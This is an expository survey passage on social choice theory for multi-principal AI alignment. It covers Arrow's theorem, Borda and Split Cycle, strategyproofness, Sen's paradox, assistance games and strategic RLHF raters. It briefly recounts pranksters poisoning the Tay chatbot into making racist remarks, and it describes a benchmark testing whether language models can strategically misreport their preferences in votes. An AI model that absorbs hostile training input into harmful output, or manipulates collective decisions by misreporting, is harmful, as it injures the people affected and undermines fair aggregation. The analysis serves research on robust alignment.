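Majority rule meets every condition except transitivity, which is why people often describe Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's cycle. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, made the connection exact by showing directly that any rule with unrestricted domain, unanimity, independence and no dictator produces a cycle for some profile. D'Antoni had already proved this for principals who are never indifferent, and Livson and Prokopenko extended it to rankings with ties.

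The proof centers on a smallest group of principals who can settle a pair against everybody else. If the group has one member, that member is a dictator. If it has more, it can be split into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the options A, B, C, the other ranks them C, A, B, and everyone outside the group ranks them B, C, A. The whole group prefers A to B, so A is above B in the combined ranking. Only one part of the group prefers C to B, and that part is too small to settle the matter alone, so B is above C. Only the other part prefers A to C, so C is above A.

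A cycle among three options might do little harm if a fourth beat all of them, so Livson and Prokopenko proved the stronger result that, for some profile, the cycle includes every option. Majority rule produces such a cycle when three principals rank four options A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and C, D, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. There is no best option, even though all three principals prefer C to D.

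They conclude that such a cycle leaves no information about which option comes first, second and so on. This holds for the four options above, but not for every cycle under their definition, which allows ties as long as at least one step is strict. Suppose the assistant ranks one action above another only if all five principals prefer it, and otherwise declares a tie. In the five-principal profile, A then ties with B, B ranks above C, and C ties with A, which counts as a cycle through all the options. But nothing ranks above A or B, so the assistant can reject C and choose either of the others.

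This consensus rule's strict preferences are transitive, but its ties are not. Allan Gibbard proved that relaxing transitivity this far, while keeping Arrow's other conditions, always leads to an *oligarchy*, a group whose members get their way when they all agree, and each of whom can stop the rule from ranking any option above one they like better. Under the consensus rule, everyone belongs to the oligarchy. This treats people equally, but it leaves the assistant unable to rank A against B, and more principals mean more ties. A smaller oligarchy leaves fewer ties but represents fewer people.

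One can relax transitivity further and require only that strict preferences never form a cycle. Suppose the assistant ranks one action above another when at least four of the five principals prefer it. No single principal has a veto under this rule. Each principal's own ranking is free of cycles, so each must disagree with at least one step of any collective cycle. The rule allows at most one dissenter per step, so a cycle needs at least five steps and cannot occur with three or four actions. With five actions, cycles are possible. If the principals hold the ranking A, B, C, D, E and its four rotations, each action beats the next by 4 to 1, and E beats A by the same margin. When there are at least as many options as principals, only a threshold of unanimity rules out cycles. This is discouraging for a language model, which has far more possible responses than raters.

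### Letting the options in between count

Maskin proposes weakening independence just enough to admit evidence about how strongly people feel. His *modified independence* requires two profiles to give the same collective order of x and y only if every principal ranks x and y in the same order in both profiles, with the same number of options between them. When two of the five principals switch from B, C, A to B, A, C, the number of options they place between B and A falls from one to zero. The modified condition therefore allows the Borda rule to reverse the collective order of A and B, which Arrow's condition forbids.

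A simple probability argument supports counting the options that a principal ranks between two others. Suppose a principal's satisfaction with three actions is 10, 6 and 0, and an observer doesn't know which action has which value. If the principal ranks C between A and B, the gap between A and B is 10. If C ranks below both, the gap is 4, and if C ranks above both, it is 6. The gap between the highest and lowest values is the largest whatever the three values are. So the expected gap between A and B is larger for principals who rank C between them, provided that the observer has no prior reason to distinguish the three actions. Responses that a developer samples independently from one language model meet this condition before anyone reads them, but a response that somebody writes as a slightly worse version of B does not.

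Modified independence still rules out some familiar failures. In Maskin's example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 25% rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump, and 35% rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio. Plurality elects Trump, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win with 60% of first-place votes. No voter ranks Rubio between the other two in either case, so modified independence requires the same order of Kasich and Trump in both, and plurality violates it.

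Maskin concludes that modified independence is strong enough to prevent spoilers, but he counts a candidate as a spoiler only if it changes the result because some voters rank it first. In the five-principal profile, C's presence puts B ahead of A even though nobody ranks C first, and modified independence permits this.

Maskin's main theorem shows that the Borda rule is the only rule that satisfies modified independence together with several other requirements. The rule must accept every profile, treat all principals alike and all options alike, and respond to added support. It must also be continuous, so it cannot jump between a win for A and a win for B without passing through a tie. Finally, if separate groups each arrive at the same ranking without ties, the top option must still come top when the groups combine. Maskin calls this ranking consistency.

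A special case shows why. Suppose a third of the population holds each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the rule put A above B, then renaming A as B, B as C and C as A would put B above C. But renaming leaves the same three rankings with the same shares, so a rule that treats principals equally must put A above B and B above C in the same profile. Renaming again puts C above A, which completes a cycle. A and B must therefore tie.

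In that population, two-thirds prefer A to B. Everyone who prefers A to B places them next to each other, and everyone who prefers B to A places C between them. Under modified independence, therefore, only the share of people who prefer A to B can affect how the two are ranked. A share of two-thirds gives a tie, so by responsiveness a larger share puts A ahead and a smaller one puts B ahead. The Borda rule ranks them the same way. The five-principal profile uses only two of these rankings, and B comes first because only 60% prefer A to B, less than two-thirds. Within this restricted set of rankings, the Borda rule also satisfies Arrow's full independence, because the order in which someone ranks two options already determines how many lie between them.

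Ranking consistency and continuity extend the result to other profiles, and the theorem needs both. Maskin reports a rule for three options, devised by Gabriel Gendler, that meets every requirement except ranking consistency. Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares of principals who rank A one or two places above B, and p₋₁ and p₋₂ for the shares who rank B one or two places above A. The Borda rule puts A above B when

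$$2p_2 + p_1 - p_{-1} - 2p_{-2} > 0$$

whereas Gendler's rule does so when

$$(6 + p_2 + p_{-1})(2p_2 - p_{-1}) + (6 + p_1 + p_{-2})(p_1 - 2p_{-2}) > 0$$

Suppose one principal ranks the actions A, C, B, two rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A and B tie under the Borda rule, but Gendler's expression comes to −0.24, so his rule puts B above A. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs further rules of this kind, for infinite populations and for large enough finite ones. Modified independence is therefore not enough to derive the Borda rule, and anyone who accepts it still needs a reason to accept ranking consistency. Maskin accepts ranking consistency because he knows of no voting method in actual use that violates it.

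He also assumes a continuum of voters, whereas an assistant might have only five people sharing it. He left open whether the result holds for a finite number of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, answer that it does if one replaces continuity with a new condition that small changes in preferences must not have excessive effects.

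Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken independence differently. They combine a condition they call Coherent IIA with five widely accepted ones and also arrive at a single method, Split Cycle. It upholds every majority victory except those that are the weakest in some cycle of majorities. The five-principal profile has no cycle, so A defeats B. The two ways of weakening independence therefore lead to different actions for the same five principals, and choosing between them means deciding whether C's position is evidence about A and B.

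### Whether the theorem limits AI alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF by treating each rater as a voter and each sequence of prompts and answers as an option. If the developer's rule for combining the raters' preferences satisfies unanimity, independence and transitivity, it must give all the authority to one rater. Mishra thinks avoiding a dictator is not enough for democracy, since a rule that gave all the power to two raters would still be undemocratic. He concludes that no unique voting rule can align a system with everyone while treating raters equally. He also uses Sen's theorem on individual rights to argue that RLHF cannot respect every user's private preferences, so any system trained this way will be misaligned with each user in some respect.

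Mishra warns that two developers might hire raters with similar preferences and still produce different models because they combine the ratings differently, which would make the models hard to audit. He therefore wants developers to publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users, and preferably to agree on one rule. He also recommends building models for particular tasks or groups instead of one model for everyone.

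The advice is sensible, but Arrow's theorem doesn't establish the conclusion about democracy. The Borda and Copeland rules treat all raters equally, respect unanimity and always return a ranking. They violate independence, but Maskin and other critics dispute that a democratic procedure needs it. The theorem also doesn't rule out a unique right rule. Many rules remain if independence is dropped, but further conditions can narrow them to one, as Maskin's result and Split Cycle illustrate. A single system will disappoint somebody whenever people want incompatible things from it, but showing that doesn't take a theorem. Mishra accepts that this is obvious and intends his claim to be stronger.

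Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, object to applying results about elections to RLHF without adjustment. An election usually has a short, fixed list of candidates whom every voter can rank. In RLHF, each rater compares a few samples from an unlimited supply of prompts and responses, few raters see any particular sample, and the raters may not represent the public. The reward model also has to score any response, including those no rater has seen, rather than pick a winner. They consider it naive to infer from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is unworkable, because the properties a procedure needs depend on the decision.

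They therefore rewrite some of the standard conditions. Their version of unanimity covers people who were never asked and responses that nobody has rated. If everyone in the population prefers one response to another by more than some margin, the two responses' scores must differ by more than that margin. They see no clear equivalent for the requirement that an option with a majority of first places must win, since a reward model isn't meant to pick a single winner. They also think strategic voting is less of a concern when there are so many options.

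These differences matter for how one trains and tests a reward model, but the theorem still applies despite most of them. Sampling raters introduces error, but combining rankings would still be difficult if the whole public ranked every response. Adding more responses doesn't help, because the theorem already applies with three. Numerical scores always form a transitive ranking, so a method that builds them from rankings alone, and accepts any combination of rankings from the raters, still has to give up independence or unanimity or follow a dictator. It would help if raters reported the strength of their preferences on a common scale.

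Dai and Fleisig's model in effect assumes such input. Each person attaches a weight to each feature of a text, and the person's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. They call a rule Condorcet-consistent if it follows the population's average difference in reward. They describe this as capturing majority preference, but the definition concerns the sum of utilities, so two people who strongly prefer B can outweigh three who slightly prefer A. The model also does little to restrict the possible rankings. With a single feature, people can hold only two opposite rankings and majorities can't cycle, but two features are enough to allow all six orders of three responses, unless the responses lie on a line.

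Their point about context is more persuasive. They cite the political theorist David Miller, who thinks the Borda rule often works well but some important moral decisions may call for majority rule. They also distinguish preferences that a developer can personalise from judgements that must apply to everyone. If one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, the assistant can satisfy both without a collective ranking. Arrow's theorem becomes relevant only when one policy has to serve them both, such as a policy on what the assistant should refuse to do.

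Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several systems for different groups. They point out that this could divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals might conflict.

When a single system is necessary, one of their proposals makes the choice of rule explicit. In ordinary RLHF with rankings, a single rater ranks the responses to each prompt. They suggest asking a jury to rank the same responses, combining the jurors' rankings with a rule the developer has chosen, and training the reward model on the combined ranking. Readers of the documentation could then see which rule was used and argue with it. A jury takes more labour, since five jurors have to produce five rankings for each prompt instead of one.

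Publishing the rule would not stop its ranking from depending on the option set. If the five principals were the jury and the developer used the Borda rule, the reward model would learn to rank B above A when the sample happened to include C, and A above B when it did not.

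## Impossibility results for single choices, manipulation and rights

An assistant that has to act needs to choose only one action, and the order of the rejected actions may never matter. Arrow's theorem concerns full rankings, but rules that only pick a winner face a similar impossibility once principals can misreport what they want.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no principal can ever obtain an action they prefer by reporting a false ranking. Write f(R_i, R_−i) for the chosen action when principal i reports R_i and the others report R_−i. Strategyproofness requires that

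$$f(R_i, R_{-i}) \succeq_i f(R_i', R_{-i})$$

for every true ranking R_i, every false ranking R_i′ and every set of reports from the others, where ⪰_i is i's true preference.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*. If principals may hold any rankings and at least three options can win, a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one principal always gets their favourite of the options that can win. With only two options, majority vote is strategyproof, because a false report can only help the option the principal likes less.

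### Misreporting under the Borda and Copeland rules

Suppose the assistant applies the Borda rule to the five-principal profile (three rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A) and breaks ties alphabetically.

| Reports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One supporter of A reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| All three supporters of A report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
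| The other two also switch, to C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

A single supporter of A can change the winner by falsely ranking B last. If all three of A's supporters do this, the other two principals can respond by ranking C first, since they prefer C to A. C then wins, although all five principals prefer B to C.

The Copeland rule chooses A in this profile, and the two principals who dislike A cannot change that by misreporting, because they already rank it last. But the rule can be manipulated when majorities form a cycle, as when three principals rank the actions A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If A wins, the second principal can report C, B, A. C then beats each of the other actions by two votes to one and wins, and the second principal prefers C to A. A similar misreport works if B or C wins, so no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is strategyproof.

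Single-peaked preferences avoid this impossibility result, as they did Arrow's theorem. Suppose each principal names an amount to spend and the assistant spends the median. Someone who wants to spend more than the median can move it only by naming an amount below it, which is worse for them. Honesty is therefore always a best strategy.

The theorem shows that a profitable misreport exists for some profile, but a principal still has to find it. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether language models can. The model receives its true ranking, the other ballots and the voting rule, and a program checks every ballot the model could have cast. The design has 600 elections under five voting rules, but the team has so far published only baselines, with no results for language models. The paper also describes earlier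 work in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda rule was comparatively easy for the networks to exploit, and instant runoff was comparatively hard.

### The link to Arrow's theorem

Strategyproofness is closely related to Arrow's independence through a condition called *monotonicity*. If a rule picks x and the principals then change their rankings without moving any option from below x to above it, monotonicity requires the rule to pick x again. Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite published the connection between monotonicity and strategyproofness in 1977, and Klaus and Bochet (2013) describe it as an equivalence in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*.

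One direction has a short proof. Suppose one principal changes their ranking in the permitted way and the winner changes from x to y. If they ranked y above x before the change, then while holding the old ranking they could have gained by reporting the new one. If they ranked x above y, they still do after the change, so while holding the new ranking they can gain by reporting the old one. In either case, the rule is not strategyproof.

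The Borda rule violates monotonicity. In the five-principal profile, A overtakes B when two principals move C to last place, even though no option has moved above B in any principal's ranking.

To get from monotonicity to Arrow's theorem, we can use the rule for single choices to build a ranking. To compare A with B, we move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keep each principal's order of the two, and see which one the rule picks. It must pick one of them if it is monotonic and always accepts a unanimous first choice. By monotonicity, the result depends only on how the principals order A and B, which is Arrow's independence condition. The comparisons cannot form a cycle, because if we move A, B and C to the top together, whichever action wins must also win its separate comparisons with the other two. Arrow's theorem then implies that there is a dictator. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite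 theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a single proof that yields both theorems.

Gibbard's 1973 version also covers procedures that don't ask for rankings, such as those where people give scores, approve some of the actions, or demonstrate what they want. If people can hold any preferences, at least three outcomes are possible, and nobody is a dictator, then somebody will sometimes need to know what the others are doing before they can choose their best move.

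### Choosing by lottery

A rule that turns rankings into a lottery over the options can give every principal some influence. Such a rule is strategyproof if no principal can raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever utilities lie behind their true ranking. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) proves that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a mixture, with fixed odds, of *unilateral* rules, in which only one principal can affect the outcome, and *duple* rules, in which only two fixed options can win.

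For example, the assistant could draw two of the three actions at random and hold a majority vote between them. In the five-principal profile, this gives A a probability of two-thirds and B one-third. But if all five principals put C first, the assistant would still draw A and B a third of the time and choose one of them.

Requiring the assistant to accept a unanimous first choice rules out duple rules, because each of them excludes some option that everyone might put first. It also means that a unilateral rule must choose C if everyone puts C first. Since a unilateral rule responds to only one principal, it must then choose C whenever that principal puts C first, whatever the others want. The only rule left is *random dictatorship*, which picks a principal with fixed odds and follows their first choice.

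If each principal is equally likely to be picked, random dictatorship chooses A with 60% probability and B with 40% in the five-principal profile. That seems fair to the individuals, but the method ignores every preference below first place, so an action that everyone ranks second can never win.

Gibbard's theorem also implies that no strategyproof lottery rule always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, as Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. In the three-principal cycle, for example, any lottery gives some probability to an action that one principal ranks last. If that principal likes their second choice almost as much as their first, they would prefer the second choice for certain to the lottery. They can get it by ranking it first, because that makes it the Condorcet winner. Maximal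 lotteries always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, so they can be manipulated too.

Random dictatorship also has a problem when principals are indifferent between options. If the chosen principal doesn't care whether the assistant picks A or B, choosing between them at random may hurt someone else without benefiting the chosen principal. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of the rule to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even with a much weaker form of strategyproofness.

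### Sen's liberal paradox

Problems with choosing a single option can also arise when everyone reports their preferences honestly. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that following unanimous preferences can conflict with letting each person decide one private matter. Suppose Ann and Bob share a flat and an assistant that sets both their alarms. Each would rather sleep late, but cares more that the other gets up early.

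| Ann, from best to worst | Bob, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Only Bob gets up early | Only Ann gets up early |
| Both get up early | Both get up early |
| Both sleep late | Both sleep late |
| Only Ann gets up early | Only Bob gets up early |

If each of them has the final say over their own alarm, the assistant can't get both up early, because Ann would rather sleep late when Bob is getting up. It can't wake only one of them early either, because that person would rather sleep late when the other does. The only remaining option is to let both sleep late, but they both prefer getting up early together. So every option either overrides someone's authority over their own alarm or is worse for both than another option.

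Sen proved that no rule can accept every profile of preferences, respect unanimity, give each of at least two people the final say over a pair of options, and always leave at least one option unbeaten. He assumed neither Arrow's independence condition nor a transitive ranking, so picking a single action instead of ranking them all doesn't avoid the problem.

Ann and Bob could each agree to give up control of their own alarm. Both would gain, but each would then want to reset it, so someone would have to enforce the deal. Alternatively, the assistant could ignore what each of them wants the other to do. Both would then sleep late without any conflict, but somebody has to decide which matters are private. Mishra's use of Sen's theorem against RLHF also depends on this decision, since the conflict arises only if the developer counts people's preferences about one another's private business.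 Sen suggested that liberty might depend less on the rule than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices.

### Assistance games with several principals

An *assistance game* models a robot that acts for a person without knowing their goals and must learn them from the person's behaviour. With one person, both sides want the robot to learn correctly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different goals, each of whom may gain by misleading the robot. A second paper with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) develops it further.

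In the version they analyse most closely, people first demonstrate a task, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. The demonstrations serve as ballots, so Gibbard's theorems apply. A standard learning method makes the robot's behaviour match the average features of all the demonstrations. Suppose two people show a cleaning robot how to divide ten minutes between the kitchen and the hall. One wants 2 minutes in the kitchen and the other wants 6. If both demonstrate what they want, the robot spends 4 minutes in the kitchen. If the second person demonstrates 10 minutes instead, the robot spends 6, which is what that person wanted.

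More generally, let φ* be the features of the behaviour that person i wants from the robot, and φ_j the features of person j's demonstration. With N people, i should give a demonstration whose features are as close as possible to

$$N\varphi^* - \sum_{j \neq i} \varphi_j$$

Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find the best such demonstration in polynomial time, so computational difficulty offers little protection. In a small grid world, they found that the same person should be honest when paired with one partner and mislead the robot when paired with another.

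Their remedy is to learn from behaviour that matters to the demonstrator. Let β be the weight a person gives to the reward from their own demonstration, relative to the reward from the robot's later behaviour. Suppose the demonstration and the later behaviour are each a single action, and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A misleading demonstration then loses the person at least β and gains them at most M. So if β is greater than M, everyone should demonstrate the action they really like best, whatever rule the robot uses. In longer tasks, the total reward from the robot's behaviour can exceed M, so this argument requires a larger β.

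A smaller β can still help. Consider a plurality vote with three people, three actions and random tie-breaking, where each person's utilities a ≥ b ≥ c add up to 1. If one of the other two votes for a person's second choice and the other votes for their third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie with an expected utility of 1/3, while a vote for the second choice guarantees b. The false vote is better if b exceeds 1/3, which holds for a third of possible utilities. If the vote is also a demonstration with β = 1, lying loses the voter a further a − b, so it is better for only a ninth of possible utilities.

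Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences for the person who makes them. But those consequences may have to be severe. In the researchers' grid world, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above about 100.

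Honest demonstrations may still give the robot too little information. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose rewarding people only for actions they haven't already chosen, so that they reveal their rankings one action at a time. The robot then chooses with probabilities based on those rankings. With m actions, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(m log m) times what this method achieves on average, so the guarantee weakens as the number of actions grows. The method also relies on people preferring earlier rewards.

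### Raters who try to steer a reward model

Raters who compare responses for RLHF usually have no stake in which response they mark as better, so they lose little by lying. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that raters can gain by misreporting when a reward model implicitly uses the Borda rule.

If a method estimates each rater's reward function and adds the results, a rater can gain by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two responses. Response *a* has a value of 1/2 on each of two features, while *b* has 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One rater cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. The total reward is 1 for *a* and 3/4 for *b*, so the system should choose *a*. But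 if the first rater claims to care three times as much, the apparent totals become 2 and 2.25, and the system chooses *b*. The first rater's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second rater's falls from 1/2 to 0. Rescaling everyone's scores to a common spread would limit this kind of exaggeration.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof method for k raters can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible total reward. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, they argue, such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed responses. Suppose it follows a rater who values a at 1 and b at slightly less, while everyone else values a at 0 and b at 1. The method then chooses a, for a total reward of 1, although b would have given nearly k. With five raters, a strategyproof method can therefore lose four-fifths of the achievable reward, however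 many comparisons it collects.

They avoid this bound by making a stronger assumption, that the system can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses cautiously within the range of error. A rater who exaggerates can't move the median further in the direction they want, so only estimation error leaves anything to gain. With d features and n comparisons per rater, that gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the possible behaviours well. The loss in average reward is of the order of

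$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

so the method needs many raters and even more comparisons from each. The assumption about features is demanding, since a thorough answer, for instance, is usually a long one. The first term also relies on the median being close to the mean. If three-fifths of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it −10, the median is 1 and the mean is −3.4, however many raters there are.

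Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each participant pays for the loss that their report imposes on the others. The exaggerating rater in the example would pay 1/2 to gain 1/4, and an honest one would pay nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this approach to work by Sun and colleagues in 2024 and mentions older schemes that base payments on how a person's answers compare with other people's. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. In 2024, Hao and Duan proposed giving more weight over time to raters who prove accurate, which makes more sense when there is a correct answer than when raters want different things.

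Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, remove the incentive to exaggerate by counting only which of two responses each rater prefers. They assume that the system will face a series of such choices, that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that these utilities add up across choices. If the system settles each choice by a vote, raters gain nothing by exaggerating. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because each vote has only two options. Majorities on different pairs may form a cycle, but this is a problem only when someone asks the system for the best of three responses.

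Random dictatorship is also strategyproof under these assumptions. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model with suitably random answers can give every rater the same expected benefit as random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as one likes. But random dictatorship gives strong feelings no more weight than weak ones. If four raters prefer one response by 0.1 each and a fifth prefers the other by 10, the first response wins four times out of five. In the worst case, total welfare can fall short of the best possible by an unlimited amount. On four sets of real judgements, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total. On the language model responses, however, it left some of the 2,387 raters worse off than choosing between responses at random would have.

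They also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools all the comparisons, becomes strategyproof if honest raters always choose the response they prefer and the training comparisons match those the system will later face. This is compatible with the results about exaggeration because the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise estimate how strongly each rater feels, whereas an error-free choice shows only which response the rater prefers. Real choices are noisier, so a rater who slightly prefers one response might honestly choose it 55% of the time, and could gain influence by choosing it every time.

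## Adding up utilities and the choice of scale

Arrow's theorem is about rules that see only rankings, so an obvious way round it is to collect numbers. Suppose three principals score the actions as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Principal 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Principal 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 3 |

B has the highest total, and it still beats A by 14 to 12 when C becomes unavailable. Adding scores always yields a ranking, respects unanimity, has no dictator and ranks A against B using only the scores for those two options. But all of this relies on a point from principal 3 meaning the same as a point from principal 1.

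### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists usually derive such numbers from choices between gambles. Principal 1's score of 4 for B means they are indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C, since two-thirds of 6 is 4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising the expected value of a utility function.

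In 1955 John Harsanyi applied the same conditions to a group. Suppose the group's preferences over lotteries also meet them, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, writes the result as

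$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

where p is a lottery, V_i is principal i's expected utility, and c and the weights w_i are constants.

The proof relies on one idea, that the group must be indifferent between two lotteries if they give every principal the same expected utility. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. Suppose a fourth action, D, is worth 5, 5 and 3 to the three principals. Each of them is indifferent between D and a coin toss between A and B. The group must be indifferent too, so its utility for D is halfway between its utilities for A and B. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, and a function that preserves all mixtures must be linear.

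The indifference condition allows negative weights. Pitis deliberately keeps it this weak so that a group can oppose a sociopath's wishes when nobody else cares either way. The weights become positive if the group is required to prefer whatever benefits someone and harms nobody. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Two people who are each 90% sure of winning a bet against each other will both want the bet, although no single forecast gives both an expected gain.

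The theorem doesn't specify the weights. If principals 1 and 2 have a weight of 1 and principal 3 has a weight of w, A's total is 12 and B's is 8 + 6w, so B leads only when w is above two-thirds. Multiplying principal 3's utilities by ten, or adding ten to each, describes exactly the same choices between lotteries, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody has chosen the units. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between her options is twice as great as the difference between his.

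Harsanyi's theorem also applies to one profile at a time. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) regard this version as harmless because it shows only what form an acceptable rule must have. They point out that versions linking the weights for different profiles need a condition much like Arrow's independence.

### Utilities that cannot be compared

In 1970 Amartya Sen put utility functions in place of rankings in Arrow's framework. If a principal's zero and unit are arbitrary, changing them should not affect the result:

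$$f(u_1, \dots, u_n) = f(a_1u_1 + b_1, \dots, a_nu_n + b_n)$$

for any positive numbers a_i and any numbers b_i. Independence now says that the collective ranking of two options depends only on the principals' utilities for those two. Sen showed that with this requirement Arrow's impossibility returns.

To see why, suppose each principal ranks A and B the same way in two profiles. For each principal, we can choose a_i and b_i that convert their utilities for A and B in the first profile into those in the second. For example, multiplying by 50 and subtracting 200 turns 6 and 4 into 100 and 0. This rescaling doesn't change the collective ranking, and it gives the two profiles identical utilities for A and B, so by independence the rule must order A and B the same way in both. The collective order of A and B therefore depends only on how the principals rank them, and Arrow's theorem applies.

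Rescaling a principal's utilities does not change the relative position of a third option. Principal 3 puts C halfway between A and B, while principals 1 and 2 put B two-thirds of the way from C to A. These positions carry information about strength of preference, but independence forbids the rule from using it to rank A against B. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) cites several later proofs besides Sen's that von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences alone do not avoid the impossibility.

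Comparisons between people would avoid this problem, and many of them seem obvious. Greaves and Lederman say that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference between them was greater than the benefit a child gets from an extra scoop of ice cream. Some philosophers have tried to ground such comparisons in *extended preferences*, such as a preference for being Agnes and eating meat over being Brandon and eating meat. But people's extended preferences also differ and have to be combined, and Greaves and Lederman prove that a variant of Arrow's theorem applies to combining them. They recommend that supporters of the approach give up its independence condition.

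### Scaling every principal from 0 to 1

A simple way to create a common unit is to give each principal's best option 1 and their worst option 0. For an option set S, the rescaled utility is

$$\hat u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min_S u_i}{\max_S u_i - \min_S u_i}$$

In the example, the sums are 2 for A, 2.33 for B and 0.5 for C, so B wins. Without C, the sums are 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins.

C is the worst option for principals 1 and 2. While C is available, they each score A a third of a point above B. When C is removed, B becomes their worst option and the gap grows to a whole point. Principal 3 gives B 1 and A 0 either way.

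With only two options, every principal who isn't indifferent gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the method becomes a majority vote. It therefore violates option-set consistency when majorities form a Condorcet cycle, as the Borda and Copeland rules do.

### Mean-max and variance scaling

Someone unsure which moral theory is right faces the same mathematical problem, because each theory has its own unit. Armstrong discusses several solutions in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents his work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill. *Mean-max* scaling gives every principal the same difference between the utility of their best option and their average utility across all the options. *Variance* scaling divides each principal's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's variance is 1. The table shows both scalings for the three principals,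 with each option counted equally in the averages.

| Method | A, B and C | A and B only | A, B, C and a copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range (0 to 1) | B by 0.33 | A by 1 | B by 0.33 |
| Mean-max | B by 0.5 | A by 2 | A by 0.4 |
| Variance | B by 0.85 | A by 2 | B by 0.78 |

The leads are in different units, so only their signs and their changes within a row matter. All three methods switch from B to A when C drops out, because each becomes a majority vote when there are two options.

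The scaling methods differ when somebody adds a copy of an option. A second A raises the average score for principals 1 and 2, bringing it closer to their best score, and lowers the average for principal 3. Mean-max scaling then stretches the utilities of principals 1 and 2 and shrinks principal 3's, enough to make A win. The copy also affects variance scaling, but not enough to change the winner here. Copies don't affect range scaling, since they can't change anyone's best or worst score.

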